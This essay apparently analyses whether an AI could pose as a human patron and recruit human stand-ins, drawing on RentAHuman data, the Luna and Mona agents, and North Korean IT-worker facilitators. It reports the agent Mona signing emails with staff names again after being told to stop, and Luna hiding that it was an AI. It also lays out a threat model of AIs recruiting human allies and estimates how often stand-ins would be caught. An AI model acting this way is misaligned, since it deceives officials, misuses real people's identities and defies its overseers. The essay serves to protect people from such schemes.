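AI agents may not have decided to post those 99 tasks, since a person can write a short program that posts tasks. Conversely, an AI can post tasks through a browser. Some accounts behaved in ways that suggest automation. One posted 20 tasks, typically 28 seconds apart, under the names "User", "Claude" and "AnalogLabor". Another told workers to send their results to an address that works only on the poster's own computer, which suggests that nobody had checked the instructions. This is good evidence that software posted these accounts' tasks, but it doesn't show whether a human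 had chosen the goal.

Workers could not tell whether a client was a person or an AI. The platform labelled the poster "human" on 300 of the 303 tasks, so the label must have appeared on at least 96 of the 99 that came through software connections. Someone who relied on the label could have worked for an AI while believing the client was a person.

The two researchers separately judged whether each task looked like a security risk, then discussed the 24 on which they disagreed. They report a Cohen's kappa of 0.86, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. That seems too high for 24 disagreements. If each researcher flagged about one task in six, the score would be roughly 0.72, which still suggests they applied similar standards.

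Mehta and Deshkumar sorted the risky tasks into six classes, such as creating accounts in bulk and gathering information about places. The classes add up to 35 tasks, but they count 51 abusive tasks elsewhere in the paper, so the abusive share of tasks was between 12% and 17%. Earlier research they cite found that about 30% of jobs on Freelancer.com, an ordinary platform, involved abuse. RentAHuman's customers were not unusually abusive by that standard, though the studies may have defined abuse differently.

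Four tasks involved impersonating someone else, at a median offer of 60 dollars an hour. In the most explicit one, the poster wanted a native English speaker to play a software engineer in job interviews and then in daily team meetings, with "discretion and confidentiality at all times". The poster offered 1,800 dollars for 30 hours of work. A related offer from the same poster drew 72 applications. Some of those applicants may not have understood the job, although the demand for discretion gave them a reason to question it.

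This is close to what the FBI warned employers about, where one person passes the interview and another does the job. However, the interviews could well have been remote, and a human probably posted the offer, since it came through the web interface. The case shows that people will apply to pose as someone else for a client they don't know, but it is weaker evidence that they would do it for an AI, or with a forged document in front of a notary.

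Few of the tasks required someone to be in a particular place. Mehta and Deshkumar count 14 on-site tasks but give their share as 8.3%, which would be 25 tasks. In one, an account named "Clawdia", connected through MCP, requested someone to meet a man at the door of a venue in Barcelona at exactly 19:30 with a cold soft drink. Another task was to find a named individual in San Francisco and make contact in person. Dana's café meeting would be no more unusual than either task.

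Median pay was only 25 dollars per worker, and pay ranged from 1 to 1,000 dollars, excluding two joke offers of about a million dollars. The median covers all kinds of task, including following social media accounts for a dollar, so it is a poor guide to the cost of hiring someone to play Mr Keller convincingly. Even so, a patron who can pay Dana 5,000 dollars a month could easily outbid most customers on the site.

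### Many applicants, few hired

Most of these offers went unfilled. The 303 tasks had places for 12,049 workers, because a single task could ask for hundreds of people. The paper's breakdown by channel shows that posters had filled 0.8% of the places overall and 0.3% of those in tasks posted through MCP. The text says that 295 of the 303 tasks were at least partly filled, which is hard to reconcile with the 168 that were still open and the 50 that posters had cancelled. If 295 is the number of places filled, the rate was 2.4%.

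Workers were keen, with roughly 100 to 300 applications for every filled place, depending on which fill rate is right. That range is based on 29,953 applications, the sum of the breakdown by channel, although the text gives 50,953.

Of the 37 tasks marked "completed", 35 recorded no filled places, so the label did not mean that someone had been hired. Mehta and Deshkumar suspect that some posters got what they wanted from applicants and then never hired or paid them. One of the researchers tested this by following an Instagram page, as a task requested, and sending a screenshot. The poster never accepted the application or paid. This was only one trial, and on a new site some posters may have lost interest.

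An AI patron could therefore expect plenty of applicants, but these figures are weak evidence of whether any of them would turn up at a café on Saturday and play the part well. They also come from the site's first weeks, when curiosity and publicity stunts were probably common. More than half of the tasks dated from the first five days.

RentAHuman was still running in late 2026. In October, iProfesional's *La plataforma donde agentes de IA pueden contratar a personas* (2026) described its tasks as usually brief. In early December, RentAHuman's homepage, *Hire humans for any task*, advertised more than 787,000 profiles. The platform had reported 539,000 workers within two weeks of its launch. The homepage invites customers to send someone to inspect a shop or collect a package, and to "choose who represents you on the ground".

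The homepage doesn't say how many tasks have been completed, and it's easy to create a profile and then forget about it. But people who signed up for a service with the slogan "Give your AI a body" are unlikely to be surprised that a client is an AI. The site also gives the client some control over the result by holding the payment until the client has reviewed proof that the worker did the task.

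### Luna's shop in San Francisco

Andon Labs, a startup that tests how AI agents behave when running real businesses, has gone further than posting single tasks. In April 2026 it opened a shop in San Francisco managed by an agent called Luna. The company gave Luna $100,000, a corporate card and internet access, and told it to make a profit, according to The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human* (2026). Luna chose the stock, set the prices, commissioned a mural and hired the staff.

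Luna, an AI that ran a shop, interviewed job applicants by video call with its camera off. PYMNTS's *Inside a Retail Store Run Entirely by AI* reports that when one applicant asked why, Luna replied, "I'm an AI. I have no face." Others may have finished the process without knowing they were dealing with an AI. Luna had left this out of the job advertisement, reasoning that it would confuse candidates and probably drive away good ones. The Italian newspaper Il Sole 24 Ore adds that Luna also didn't tell suppliers it was an AI, but did tell the local press that an AI ran the shop.

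For a while, some applicants and suppliers were dealing with an AI that they could easily have taken for an ordinary shop manager. Luna only had to keep quiet and let them make the usual assumptions, without inventing a human identity. It told the truth when one applicant asked about the camera, which is a good reason for Dana to ask Keller directly whether he is an AI. But an AI more determined than Luna to protect a false identity could lie.

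Luna did make false claims about physical acts. It offered to visit a studio, although it had no body. It also said it had signed the shop's lease, when its human founders had signed it. PYMNTS writes that the law required a human notary, although a California lease needs one only if the parties want to record it. Luna may have been confused about the lease, since it also wrongly told a reporter that the shop sold tea. Dana would have the same reason to doubt a claim like this whether it was a lie or a mistake.

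In the blog post *On Running a Real Business*, Luna described its limits more accurately. It wrote that it had no body and could not stock shelves or move furniture, so it asked the staff or "the Board" to do physical tasks. It had access to the bank account, email and a phone system, and said it made dozens of decisions a day, most of them without human input. This is an AI's account of its own independence, so it is weaker evidence than a log of who made each decision.

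Luna had people available but directed them poorly. It tried to hire a painter for the shopfront and chose one in Afghanistan, apparently because of a menu of locations. When two doctors visited in June, Luna was offline, and the employee on duty, whom nobody had authorised to take payment, could not sell them anything. An AI that sent a stand-in to meet Dana could make similar mistakes, such as choosing a man who lives too far away or leaving him without instructions when he needs them.

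Humans also had the final say in at least one serious decision. In August, Luna recommended dismissing a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, but only after Andon Labs told it to look up its own attendance policy, which it had forgotten. People at the company then reviewed the recommendation and carried out the dismissal.

### Mona's café in Stockholm

Andon Labs' second experiment brought an AI into contact with public officials. The company rented a café in Stockholm and put an agent called Mona in charge. Mona worked out which permits the business needed, found suppliers and hired two baristas, according to PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed*. Brooks (2026) reports in *The barista is human* that the baristas make and serve the coffee.

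Mona, an AI agent, needed permission to put tables outside a cafe in Stockholm. Andon Labs, quoted in Willison's *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (2026), explains that Mona applied through an online police service that did not require BankID, the electronic identity that Swedes get through their banks. Mona included a sketch of the street, which it had never seen. The police sent the application back for revision but eventually approved it.

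Here an AI passed a remote check without a stand-in. The police noticed that the sketch in the application was wrong, but the service did not establish that a human was filling in the form. A BankID login would have required a registered human to apply or lend a login. An inspector who visited the café would have met the baristas, who could have shown the inspector the street but might have known nothing about the application.

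Mona signed an email to alcohol licensing officials with the name of an Andon Labs employee because it reasoned that they would answer a human sooner. The company told it to stop, but it did it again under a different colleague's name. Neither person had agreed to sign. If the officials had called one of them in for a meeting, that person could have arrived with a genuine passport in the right name and not recognized the email.

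That is a reason to be careful even when a name turns out to be real. If Keller's name belongs to a real shipowner, Dana should contact the shipowner through an address she has found herself and ask whether he wrote to her.

Mona also asked its baristas to pick up supplies on their way to work and pay with their own credit cards, according to a post by Andon Labs quoted on the discussion site Hacker News. The baristas knew that their manager was an AI, and they had a company to reimburse them. A recruit in Dana's position might have neither advantage, and paying for a client's supplies could be her first step towards acting in his place.

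The baristas corrected some of Mona's mistakes. It ordered 120 eggs for a café without a stove and proposed cooking them in a high-speed oven, but gave up the idea when the staff explained that they would probably explode. Nextgov/FCW's *Meet Mona, the AI Who Runs a Stockholm Coffee Shop* (2026) reports that Mona stopped having sandwiches made in advance after a barista pointed out that they spoiled before anyone bought them. A human stand-in can give an AI local knowledge as well as physical help, so a cooperative one could help it avoid errors that Dana might otherwise notice.

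Willison objects that the experiment took up the time of police and suppliers who had not agreed to take part. He thinks a human should check an agent's messages before they go to people outside the experiment. Some commenters on Hacker News replied that officials receive flawed applications from humans all the time. Willison's proposal would also help with a patron check, because at least one person would know what the AI was telling people about itself.

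### What the humans supplied

Humans helped start both businesses. Andon Labs co-founder Axel Backlund told Good Morning America that he and his co-founder, Lukas Petersson, had signed the lease in San Francisco. The Express Tribune (2026) reports that the company signed another lease in Stockholm and handed it over to the AI with some starting capital. Andon Labs formally employs the staff in both cities and guarantees their pay.

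These arrangements avoided most of the problems the earlier checks would have posed. A landlord could look up the tenant, a bank could ask for the company's human owners, and a worker could see the name of a legal employer on the contract. The agents then acted in the names of those people and companies. Luna could use a bank account without applying for one, much as an AI might use an account that somebody opened years ago.

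It is less clear how much day-to-day help the agents received. Some people on Hacker News doubted that Mona really ran the café and suspected that humans prompted each step. Andon Labs' reports can't settle this, because the company has an interest in showing that its experiments work, though it has also published unflattering results. Its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) concluded that earlier agents were not ready to manage businesses by themselves and had made no meaningful profit "despite regular intervention" by the team.

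If the humans did more than they admit, the experiments are weaker evidence that an AI can organise people, but still good evidence that one human company can supply the legal identity for a lot of activity that an AI directs.

Money is another limit. The café took in about 44,000 kronor (about $4,700) in its first two weeks, when it was a novelty. *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) reports that by November it had fewer than 10 purchases on most days, and that running the AI often cost as much as the day's revenue or more. Luna's shop was also doing badly, as the title of Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) suggests. Neither agent could have paid its staff for long from its earnings.

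But it's hard for anyone to make money from a small shop, and Luna did not run on the strongest model available. Their losses don't show that an AI could never earn the few hundred dollars that hiring a stand-in for an afternoon might cost.

### Could an AI recruit human allies?

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022) that AI systems could become dangerous without bodies. He imagined many AIs, each about as capable as a human, that shared a hostile aim. They could make money online and use it to recruit human allies. They might deceive or threaten some people and win over others with a sincere promise to treat them well once the AIs were in charge. These allies could then acquire property and equipment for the AIs.

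His argument is about a conflict with humanity as a whole, but only a small part of it has to be true for Dana's problem to arise. The AI must have money or something else to offer, one person must accept, and that person must be able to do what the AI can't. The last condition is the easiest to defend, because any adult with a passport can go to a meeting or appear before a notary, and many can open a bank account.

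There is also good evidence that some people will accept such work. Recruiters on Telegram have persuaded strangers to spy and commit arson without meeting them. RentAHuman received tens of thousands of applications in its first weeks, and Mona's baristas knowingly work under an AI. Attending a meeting on behalf of a private donor would seem harmless compared with spying or arson, at least to someone who did not know what the meeting was for.

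One reply is that today's cases all rest on a human owner's money and identity. Andon Labs created the businesses, gave the agents Luna and Mona their budgets, and could end the experiments whenever it wanted. A person may also have paid for many of the RentAHuman tasks that came through software. The Next Web makes the related point that the harder question about responsibility arises only when nobody is behind the agent.

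This is a fair description of the evidence so far, and it should lower Dana's estimate that an AI with no human owner is writing to her. It is less convincing as evidence that such an AI could not find a stand-in. An owner supplies money and a legal identity, but a recruited ally could also supply the identity. The AI could get money through paid work online, by theft, or from someone who believed in its cause. It would not need to find all of this at once, because a first ally with a bank account could pay the others.

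The disagreement is therefore about whether an AI could keep an ally's cooperation without a human owner to enforce the deal. An ally who holds the account or the lease can keep the money or change the locks, and the AI can't sue him in its own name. But human criminals who hire strangers online can't go to court either, and they still get some of their work done by paying after the task or threatening people who back out. They also lose many recruits, who get scared or report them.

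An AI with an owner may be a more likely danger to Dana than one without an owner. If a company or a foreign intelligence service had an AI write as Mr Keller, that organization could provide the money, a trained stand-in and genuine documents. Dana would still be wrong about whom she served, and the AI would have to recruit only her.

### Robots

A robot could replace a human for some physical tasks, such as carrying a parcel to a door or collecting one from a locker. It could not replace one at a notary's desk or a bank counter, where the law requires an identified person, and Dana would probably notice if a robot came to meet her in the café. Someone also has to buy the robot, keep it charged and repair it, so the AI would have more bills to pay and would need to find an owner for the robot too. On RentAHuman, Mehta and Deshkumar found an account called "Bubo Dangerson" that offered 90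 dollars for the design of a robot shell, with the explanation "I need a body." The offer drew 31 applications.

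## What a stand-in tells the recruit

Suppose Dana asks for a meeting, and Keller replies that he can't come but his assistant, Ms Hale, will be in town on Thursday. Ms Hale arrives, says she represents Keller, and answers Dana's questions. She is a *delegate*, a stand-in who openly says she is acting for somebody else.

Dana has learned very little so far, because honest patrons often send delegates. In 2009 at least nine American universities received gifts totaling more than $45 million from one or more donors who dealt with them only through lawyers and other middlemen. According to CBS News' *Mystery Donors Shower Schools With $45M*, every university had to promise not to investigate who the giver was. The chancellor of the University of Colorado at Colorado Springs signed her promise at a law office in Denver.

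An honest patron's delegate can also be hard to trace. Worcester Business Journal's *A vague email, a dummy bank account & a $5M surprise* (2022) recounts how Tim Garvin, who runs the United Way charity in central Massachusetts, received a short email in November 2020 from a woman named Hillary who said she worked for a philanthropist. He searched for her online, but her name was too common. She told him by phone that the philanthropist was the billionaire author MacKenzie Scott, and asked him to tell nobody until Scott announced the gift. The charity received $5 million a few weeks later. Keller's approach would look much the same to Dana.

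### Which delegates can vouch for a patron

Dana should first ask Ms Hale whether she has met Keller in person. If they have had lunch every month for six years, she can vouch that he exists, and Dana only has to decide whether to believe her. If he hired her by email in the spring and they have never met, she knows no more than Dana does about whether he exists. Never having met him isn't a sign of bad faith, since plenty of honest assistants work remotely.

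Ms Hale's confidence that her employer is human is not evidence by itself. Professional Security quotes British government advice that a contact you share with a stranger may not have checked that the stranger is who they claim to be, "or indeed is a person at all". If she found the job on RentAHuman, she may have believed the site's "human" label.

Dana should also ask Ms Hale who appointed her. Ms Hale might name the director of Keller's family office, and Dana could then ask the director whether he has met Keller. If Ms Hale knows only the online account that booked her, Dana has nobody else to ask. A long chain of assistants and agencies adds no evidence that the patron is human unless someone in it has met the patron.

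Ms Hale is much more useful if Dana can reach her through an office that Dana found on her own. In 2017 a woman calling herself Diana Filip offered the actress Rose McGowan $60,000 to give a speech, and met her several times. She claimed to work for a wealth management firm called Reuben Capital Partners. *Harvey Weinstein Used Ex-Mossad Agents to Spy On Rose McGowan* (Morris, 2017) summarises an investigation by The New Yorker, which found that Filip worked for Black Cube, a private intelligence firm that the film producer Harvey Weinstein had hired to find out what McGowan would say about him. Black Cube would neither confirm nor deny this, and Weinstein's spokesperson denied that anyone had been a target. The owner of the address that Reuben Capital gave as its headquarters had never heard of the firm, so one phone call to the building could have revealed that something was wrong.

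*Recruitment scams*, from the British police service Report Fraud, advises job seekers to check official records to see whether an organisation exists, then contact it through its officially listed details. A website does not prove that an organisation is real. In June 2026 the FBI seized 13 websites of fake consulting firms that targeted people with US security clearances, according to ClearanceJobs' *FBI Seizes 13 Fake Consulting Websites Used to Target Security Clearance Holders* (2026). When Dana calls the office, she should ask both whether Ms Hale works there and whether the office represents Mr Keller, because a real employee could be doing a job on the side. If the office won't discuss its clients, Mr Keller can give it permission.

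Unlike most assistants, a lawyer could lose her licence for lying in a written statement. "I act for Mr Keller" could be true even if she has only ever emailed him, so Dana should ask her to state in writing that she has met him in person, has examined his passport and takes her instructions from him directly. As with any lawyer Keller names, Dana should look up the lawyer's number independently, for instance in the public register.

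Finally, Dana can ask Ms Hale to bring Keller to a later meeting. Agreeing is easy, so the promise is weak evidence until he comes. If he does come, Ms Hale's earlier answers become useful. To pass off a hired man as Keller, a patron would have to persuade her to join in the lie or fool her too, and fooling her is difficult if she has known the real Keller for years.

| Delegate | Evidence that Keller exists | Evidence of his identity | Evidence that he is in control |
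|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant who knows him only by email | Almost none | Almost none | None |
| Employee of an office Dana found herself, who sees him regularly | Good | Fair | Some, if she has watched him make decisions |
| Lawyer who states in writing that she has met him and checked his passport | Strong | Strong | Little, unless she also knows where the money comes from |

### What a refusal and a pass are worth

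The figures below illustrate how much Dana should change her mind after a refusal or a meeting. They are invented, because nobody has measured how often honest patrons or AIs refuse to meet.

Suppose Dana starts by assuming a 2% chance that no human patron exists. Out of 10,000 offers like Keller's, 200 would then come from AIs with no human patron and 9,800 from honest people. If 30% of honest patrons and 90% of AIs refuse to meet, 2,940 honest patrons and 180 AIs would refuse, so AIs would make up about 6% of the refusals. A refusal gives Dana more reason for doubt, but Keller is still very probably a person.

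She then offers several easy alternatives, such as a trip to his city, a later date or confidential confirmation from a lawyer. Suppose only 3% of the honest patrons who refused the first meeting also refuse all of these, compared with 80% of the AIs. That leaves about 88 honest patrons and 144 AIs, so the chance that no human patron exists rises to about 62%.

The same calculation works with odds. Dana multiplies her starting odds by how much likelier each refusal is from an AI than from an honest patron:

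(2 ÷ 98) × (0.90 ÷ 0.30) × (0.80 ÷ 0.03) ≈ 1.63

Odds of 1.63 to 1 are a probability of about 62%.

| What happens | Honest patrons | AIs | Chance that no human patron exists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dana has not asked yet | 9,800 | 200 | 2% |
| Keller refuses one meeting | 2,940 | 180 | 6% |
| He also refuses every alternative | 88 | 144 | 62% |
| Someone attends, and stand-ins are hard to get | 6,860 | 20 | 0.3% |
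| Someone attends, and stand-ins are cheap | 6,860 | 120 | 1.7% |

Most of the increase comes from the alternatives, because they take away the honest reasons for refusing. The result also depends heavily on the 3%. People who have already turned down one meeting are probably more private than most, and if 20% of them refused all the alternatives too, the final figure would be about 20% instead of 62%. Dana should therefore try to make her alternatives easy to accept.

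The last two rows of the table start again from 2% and assume that someone attends. If someone attends for 70% of honest patrons and only 10% of AIs, the chance that no human patron exists falls to about 0.3%. If cheap stand-ins raise the 10% to 60%, it falls only to about 1.7%, so Dana learns almost nothing from the meeting. Cheap stand-ins also make a refusal less informative. If AIs refuse only 40% of the time, one refusal raises the estimate from 2% to 2.6%.

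A delegate who can vouch for Keller is stronger evidence that he is human than one who only attends the meeting. Suppose Keller has refused one meeting, which puts the chance that he is an AI at 6%, and then sends a lawyer who gives the full written statement. If half of the honest patrons who refused could arrange this but only 2% of the AIs could, the chance falls to about 0.2%. If he instead sends an assistant who has never met him, and honest patrons do this 50% of the time and AIs 40%, the chance falls only to about 5%.

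These calculations leave out human impostors, who may be more common than AIs and have just as much reason to avoid a meeting. Suppose 2% of offers come from AIs, 10% from human impostors who refuse as often as AIs do, and 88% from honest patrons. If Keller refuses the meeting and every alternative, there is about a 15% chance that he is an AI, 76% that he is a human impostor, and 8% that he is honest. His refusals would then be a strong reason to turn down the money but a weak reason to think he is an AI.

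### Honest patrons who fail the check

In the first calculation, 88 honest patrons refuse everything Dana suggests. Some might be too ill to see anyone, or abroad for longer than she can wait. Others might not want even a lawyer to know about the gift.

Honest donors have reasons to hide. In Trust's *It takes discipline to say No to anonymous gifts* cites Indiana University research that found the most common are family concerns and a wish to avoid requests from other charities. The article also describes how several board members broke a promise of confidentiality by publicly identifying a donor who gave millions of dollars a year to the American Civil Liberties Union. A patron with that experience might well refuse to show Dana his passport.

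It is unclear how common such donors are. Some evidence comes from *donor-advised funds*, accounts at a sponsoring charity from which donors recommend gifts to other charities. In a survey covered by The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Want to Connect With DAF Donors?*, 28% of donors regularly gave completely anonymously through these funds. But an analysis cited in the magazine's *Why Your DAF Donor May Not Be Anonymous After All* suggests that donors intended fewer than 5% of transactions to be anonymous. These figures measure different things, and neither shows how often honest patrons refuse to meet. Even donors who hide from the recipient have also identified themselves to the sponsoring charity.

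Too much suspicion can be expensive. Lake (2024) reports that when Scott gave $10 million to a nonprofit lender in Georgia, the largest gift it had ever received, an employee took the notification for spam or phishing.

Garvin found a way to accept Scott's offer without knowing whether it was real. He and his finance chief opened a new bank account, put $100 in it and gave Hillary the details. If she was a fraud, they expected to lose at most $100.

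Other people received similar messages from impostors. KUOW's *Beware the swindler disguised as philanthropist MacKenzie Scott* reports that Danielle Churchill, an Australian mother of five, lost about 10,000 Australian dollars to someone posing as Scott. The fraudsters built a website for a fake bank, where she could log in and see her supposed gift, and only then asked for a few hundred dollars to get her a tax number. Garvin's money, by contrast, was in an account at a bank he had chosen himself.

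Dana could open a separate account, as Garvin did, but that would protect only her savings. Scott wanted Garvin to keep a secret for a few weeks but otherwise left him to run his charity. Keller wants Dana to keep a secret and work for him, and she could lose her job or break the law if the work turns out to be harmful.

The University of North Carolina at Asheville respected its donor's privacy but still asked the tax authorities and the Department of Homeland Security whether the $1.5 million gift was legal before accepting it. Dana can't expect such help from a federal department, but she can show the offer to her employer's legal or security office. If Keller objects even to that, she should refuse the work, although he may still be an honest man with an unusual need for privacy.

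### When a meeting goes well

A pleasant meeting can also mislead Dana. McGowan met Diana Filip several times and was right that she was meeting a real woman, but the meetings gave Filip more chances to ask about Weinstein. When McGowan mentioned that she had spoken to a New Yorker reporter, Filip quickly contacted the reporter.

A patron may even arrange the meeting himself. The Government of Canada's *Safeguarding our secrets* describes how foreign intelligence services invite people to write paid reports and then sometimes introduce them, in a foreign country, to the "clients", who are real people but also intelligence officers. If Keller offers Dana a free trip to meet him abroad, she can infer almost nothing about his motives from his willingness to attend.

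Before any meeting, Dana can write down what she wants to find out and what she would accept as proof. Afterwards she can compare her notes with that list, ideally with the colleague who came along. If she wanted to see a passport and proof of who controls the account, and the man was charming about her research but showed her neither, she should record that a man came and that she still doesn't know who he is or who controls the account.

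Dana could also meet someone who tells her the truth while an AI makes the decisions. Suppose the man in the café really is Mr Keller and the money is his. A year ago he became convinced that an AI system was better than he was at choosing which research to support. It now picks the recipients, sets their tasks and writes his emails, and he approves everything without reading it. He would pass almost every check, because he could show a genuine passport, open the bank account himself and sincerely swear that he acts for nobody else.

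Dana would be right that Keller exists and is who he says he is, but whether he is in control is debatable. He could stop her pay tomorrow, which is some evidence that he is. But if he never questions the AI's decisions, they will all go through for as long as he trusts it. The probabilities above don't cover this danger, because they count Keller as a human patron.

Dana can ask the stand-in directly who chose her and who decides what she will do next. An honest ally has no reason to hide the answer and may be proud of the arrangement. She can then ask when he last overruled the AI. If he describes a project that it recommended and he rejected, he is probably using it as an adviser. If he can't think of one, Dana should assume that her instructions come from the AI and decide whether she is willing to take them.

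### Official advice to people approached online

Governments have written a lot of advice for people in Dana's position, mostly about foreign spies. On June 3, 2026, the security services of the Five Eyes, an intelligence partnership of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States, issued a joint warning. It is about Chinese intelligence officers who pose as recruiters or consultants for fake companies outside China, according to MI5's *Five Eyes Joint Bulletin* (2026).

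The Canadian edition adds that the officers hold any interviews by video or phone, ask for a trial report on a harmless topic, and then say that the client needs more privileged information. They pay between a few hundred and several thousand dollars per report, often from the account of someone the recruit has never met. The Government of Canada advises demanding more information from a doubtful employer and lists a missing physical address as a warning sign.

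*Think before you link*, a campaign by Britain's protective security authority, the NPSA, has four steps: recognise a suspicious profile, realise the threat, report the profile to a security manager and remove it from one's network. The FBI's American version, also called *Think before you link*, adds that people should accept online contacts only if they know them or have verified their identity. MI5 also refers job seekers to a newer NPSA guide, which, according to Police Scotland's *Applicant Beware* (2026), helps people recognise suspicious advertisements and recruiters, report their concerns and break off contact.

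The most useful advice for Dana is in *Online Targeting of Current & Former U.S. Government Employees* (2025), published by NCSC, a US counterintelligence centre. It recommends validating strangers "through other means" before connecting with them, and researching both the recruiter and the company. It also tells government employees to have a security officer approve any outside job. The officer may know about similar approaches and would not lose a monthly payment by saying no.

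This advice helps people avoid a suspicious patron more than it helps them judge one who agrees to meet. Some of the warning signs also offer little protection against an AI, such as the spelling and grammatical mistakes on Canada's list, which current AI systems rarely make. Signs based on what the patron offers or asks for should stay useful longer. These include unusually high pay, pressure to move to another messaging service, and requests for information that isn't public. An AI seeking such information would eventually have to ask for it, however well it wrote.

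There is little evidence on whether the advice works. The NPSA tells organisations to record baseline figures, run the campaign for 12 weeks and then evaluate how many approaches staff report, but its briefing pack gives no results. A rise in reports could mean either that staff had become more alert or that they had received more approaches.

The best available evidence is a survey of 2,000 people who use social media for their careers, described in the University of Portsmouth's *Research reveals how fake social media accounts could be the cause of serious security breaches* (2025). Of those surveyed, 77% had received connection requests from strangers, and more than half did not feel confident about spotting a fake profile. The university concludes that the "self-policing approach" promoted by security agencies isn't working well, because one in four professionals is unprepared. That may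 be true, but the survey did not test the agencies' advice by comparing people who had received it with similar people who hadn't.

Recruits in Britain also have a legal reason to take warning signs seriously. Under the National Security Act 2023, it can be a crime to accept money or another benefit from a foreign intelligence service, even through one or two intermediaries. The Home Office's *Proxies partner pack* explains that this applies to people who knew, or "ought reasonably to have known", where the benefit came from. A recruit who took money from a friendly delegate and ignored several warnings could therefore have committed a crime even if nobody told him whom he was serving. The pack asks people to report an approach even if they are unsure or it seems trivial, and they can call the police's Anti-Terrorism Hotline anonymously.

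## What a stand-in gives investigators

If Dana reports Keller, the police can get evidence that she can't. She could ask the man in the café for his passport, but they can obtain camera footage, his phone records and the name behind the account that paid him. Each time a stand-in attends a check, he creates an *exposure point*, a moment when someone outside the scheme can see, record or question part of it.

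| What he leaves behind | Who has it | What it can show |
|---|---|---|
| A witness's memory | Dana, her colleague or a receptionist | His appearance, what he knew and whom he said he served |
| Camera footage | The café, the office building or the bank | His face, his car and anyone who came with him |
| A journal entry | The notary | His name, signature and document number, and sometimes a thumbprint |
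| An account file | The bank | His identity documents, the declared owner of the money and each payment |
| Phone records | The phone company and the phone itself | Whom he called and roughly where he was |
| Platform records | The website where someone hired him | The client's account, messages and internet address |
| Payment records | His bank, or a cryptocurrency's public ledger | The account or address that paid him |

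Footage and a notary's journal mainly help identify the stand-in. Phone, platform and payment records are more useful for finding out who sent him.

An inquiry can also start without Dana. US banks must report suspicious transactions to the Treasury without telling the customer, so a stand-in whose account receives money he can't explain may not know that the bank has reported it.

Many businesses overwrite their camera footage within weeks, so Dana should report her concerns early. She should also note exactly when and where she met the man so that the police know which footage to request.

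### How the risk of discovery adds up

Suppose a stand-in has a 5% chance of being found out each time he attends a check. This figure is invented, since nobody has measured the real one. At that rate, a patron who needs only one café meeting would avoid discovery 95% of the time.

A patron who needs 20 attendances is in a worse position. If the risks are independent, the chance that all 20 go unnoticed is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. The chance of at least one discovery is therefore:

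1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64

Discovery becomes more likely than not at the fourteenth attendance.

The risks are independent only if a discovery at one attendance doesn't make the others more likely to be discovered. This is rarely true, because the attendances usually have something in common. If one man attends them all and someone catches him at the twelfth, investigators can look for the first 11 in his phone and bank records. If the patron hires 20 strangers but pays them all from one account, investigators who catch one of them can ask the bank whom else the account has paid.

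Reusing a stand-in also changes the chance of discovery. Suppose one stand-in in five is careless and has a 25% risk of being discovered each time, while the others have no risk. The average risk is still 5%, and with 20 stand-ins chosen at random, the chance of at least one discovery is still 64%. But if one person attends all 20 times, the chance is only about 20%, because he is probably one of the careful ones.

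| Who attends | Chance of at least one discovery | What investigators can link to it |
|---|---|---|
| 20 strangers with nothing in common | 64% | One attendance |
| 20 strangers paid from one account | 64% | Potentially all 20 |
| One man, if one in five is careless | 20% | Everything he has attended |

Investigators who find a stand-in still have to find his principal. Suppose they have to trace him to the client's account, then to whoever funded it, and then to the principal, with a 50% chance of success at each step. One discovery in eight would lead to the principal. With 20 independent attendances, the chance of reaching the principal at least once would be about 12%.

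### The helpers of North Korean workers

North Korean IT workers are the closest human parallel to an AI patron that needs stand-ins. They can do a programming job from anywhere but can't easily appear in person in the United States, so they pay people there to appear for them. Investigators have caught many of these helpers.

Christina Chapman ran a *laptop farm* at her home in Arizona. Companies sent laptops there for employees they believed were in the United States, but the workers controlled the machines from abroad. The scheme used 68 stolen identities and defrauded 309 US businesses and two international ones, according to the IRS's *Arizona woman sentenced for $17M information technology worker fraud scheme* (2025). The scheme brought in more than $17 million for Chapman and North Korea. In July 2025, a judge sentenced her to 102 months in prison.

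Investigators who searched her home in October 2023 seized more than 90 laptops. She had kept notes of the company and identity that went with each one, so a single search connected employers that had no reason to know about each other. She had also received wages in her own bank accounts, sent money abroad, and shipped 49 laptops and other devices overseas, some to a Chinese city on the North Korean border.

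After Chapman's arrest, the authorities seized a website run by Oleksandr Didenko, CyberScoop reports. Didenko, a Ukrainian, sold stolen identities to overseas IT workers and pleaded guilty in November 2025.

Between June 10 and June 17, 2025, the FBI searched 21 known or suspected laptop farms in 14 states and seized about 137 laptops, according to the Justice Department. That is an average of six or seven laptops per site, far fewer than Chapman had. The department's total of 29 sites in 16 states includes eight that investigators had searched the previous October.

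The FBI's *North Korean IT Workers Expanding Use of Facilitators, Broadening Recruitment* (October 2026) reports that the workers have since moved to more laptop farms with fewer laptops at each, "to avoid single points of failure". With more helpers involved, investigators have more chances to catch one but learn less from each one they catch.

### Drug tests taken for someone else

Three Americans who pleaded guilty in November 2025 had let overseas workers use their identities to get jobs. Two of them, Alexander Paul Travis and Jason Salazar, also took drug tests in the workers' place, according to the Justice Department. *Three sentenced for facilitating computer access in North Korean sanctions evasion scheme* (Justice Department, March 2026) also lists video interviews and fingerprinting among the checks the men helped the workers pass. The workers also used bank accounts in the men's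 names.

The in-person drug tests and fingerprinting that the FBI recommends still help against someone who has only a stolen name, because he would have to find a person to attend. But an employer who thought it was hiring Travis could have used a fingerprint check to confirm that he existed and was who he said he was, but not that he would do the work himself.

The helpers took most of the risk for a small share of the money. Travis, a soldier on active duty, received at least 51,397 dollars, Salazar at least 4,500 and the third man, Audricus Phagnasay, at least 3,450. These amounts total less than 5% of the roughly 1.28 million dollars that the companies paid in wages, most of which went overseas. Travis was sentenced to 12 months in prison. The court ordered Phagnasay to forfeit 681,926 dollars, almost 200 times the minimum he is known to have earned.

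### Why the organisers stayed free

Some helpers know a lot about the people they work for. Kejia Wang, who managed one scheme from New Jersey, supervised at least five other helpers. In 2023 he travelled to China twice to meet the organisers, including a former classmate he knew was North Korean, according to the Justice Department's *Two U.S. Nationals Sentenced for Facilitating Fraudulent Remote Information Technology Worker Scheme*.

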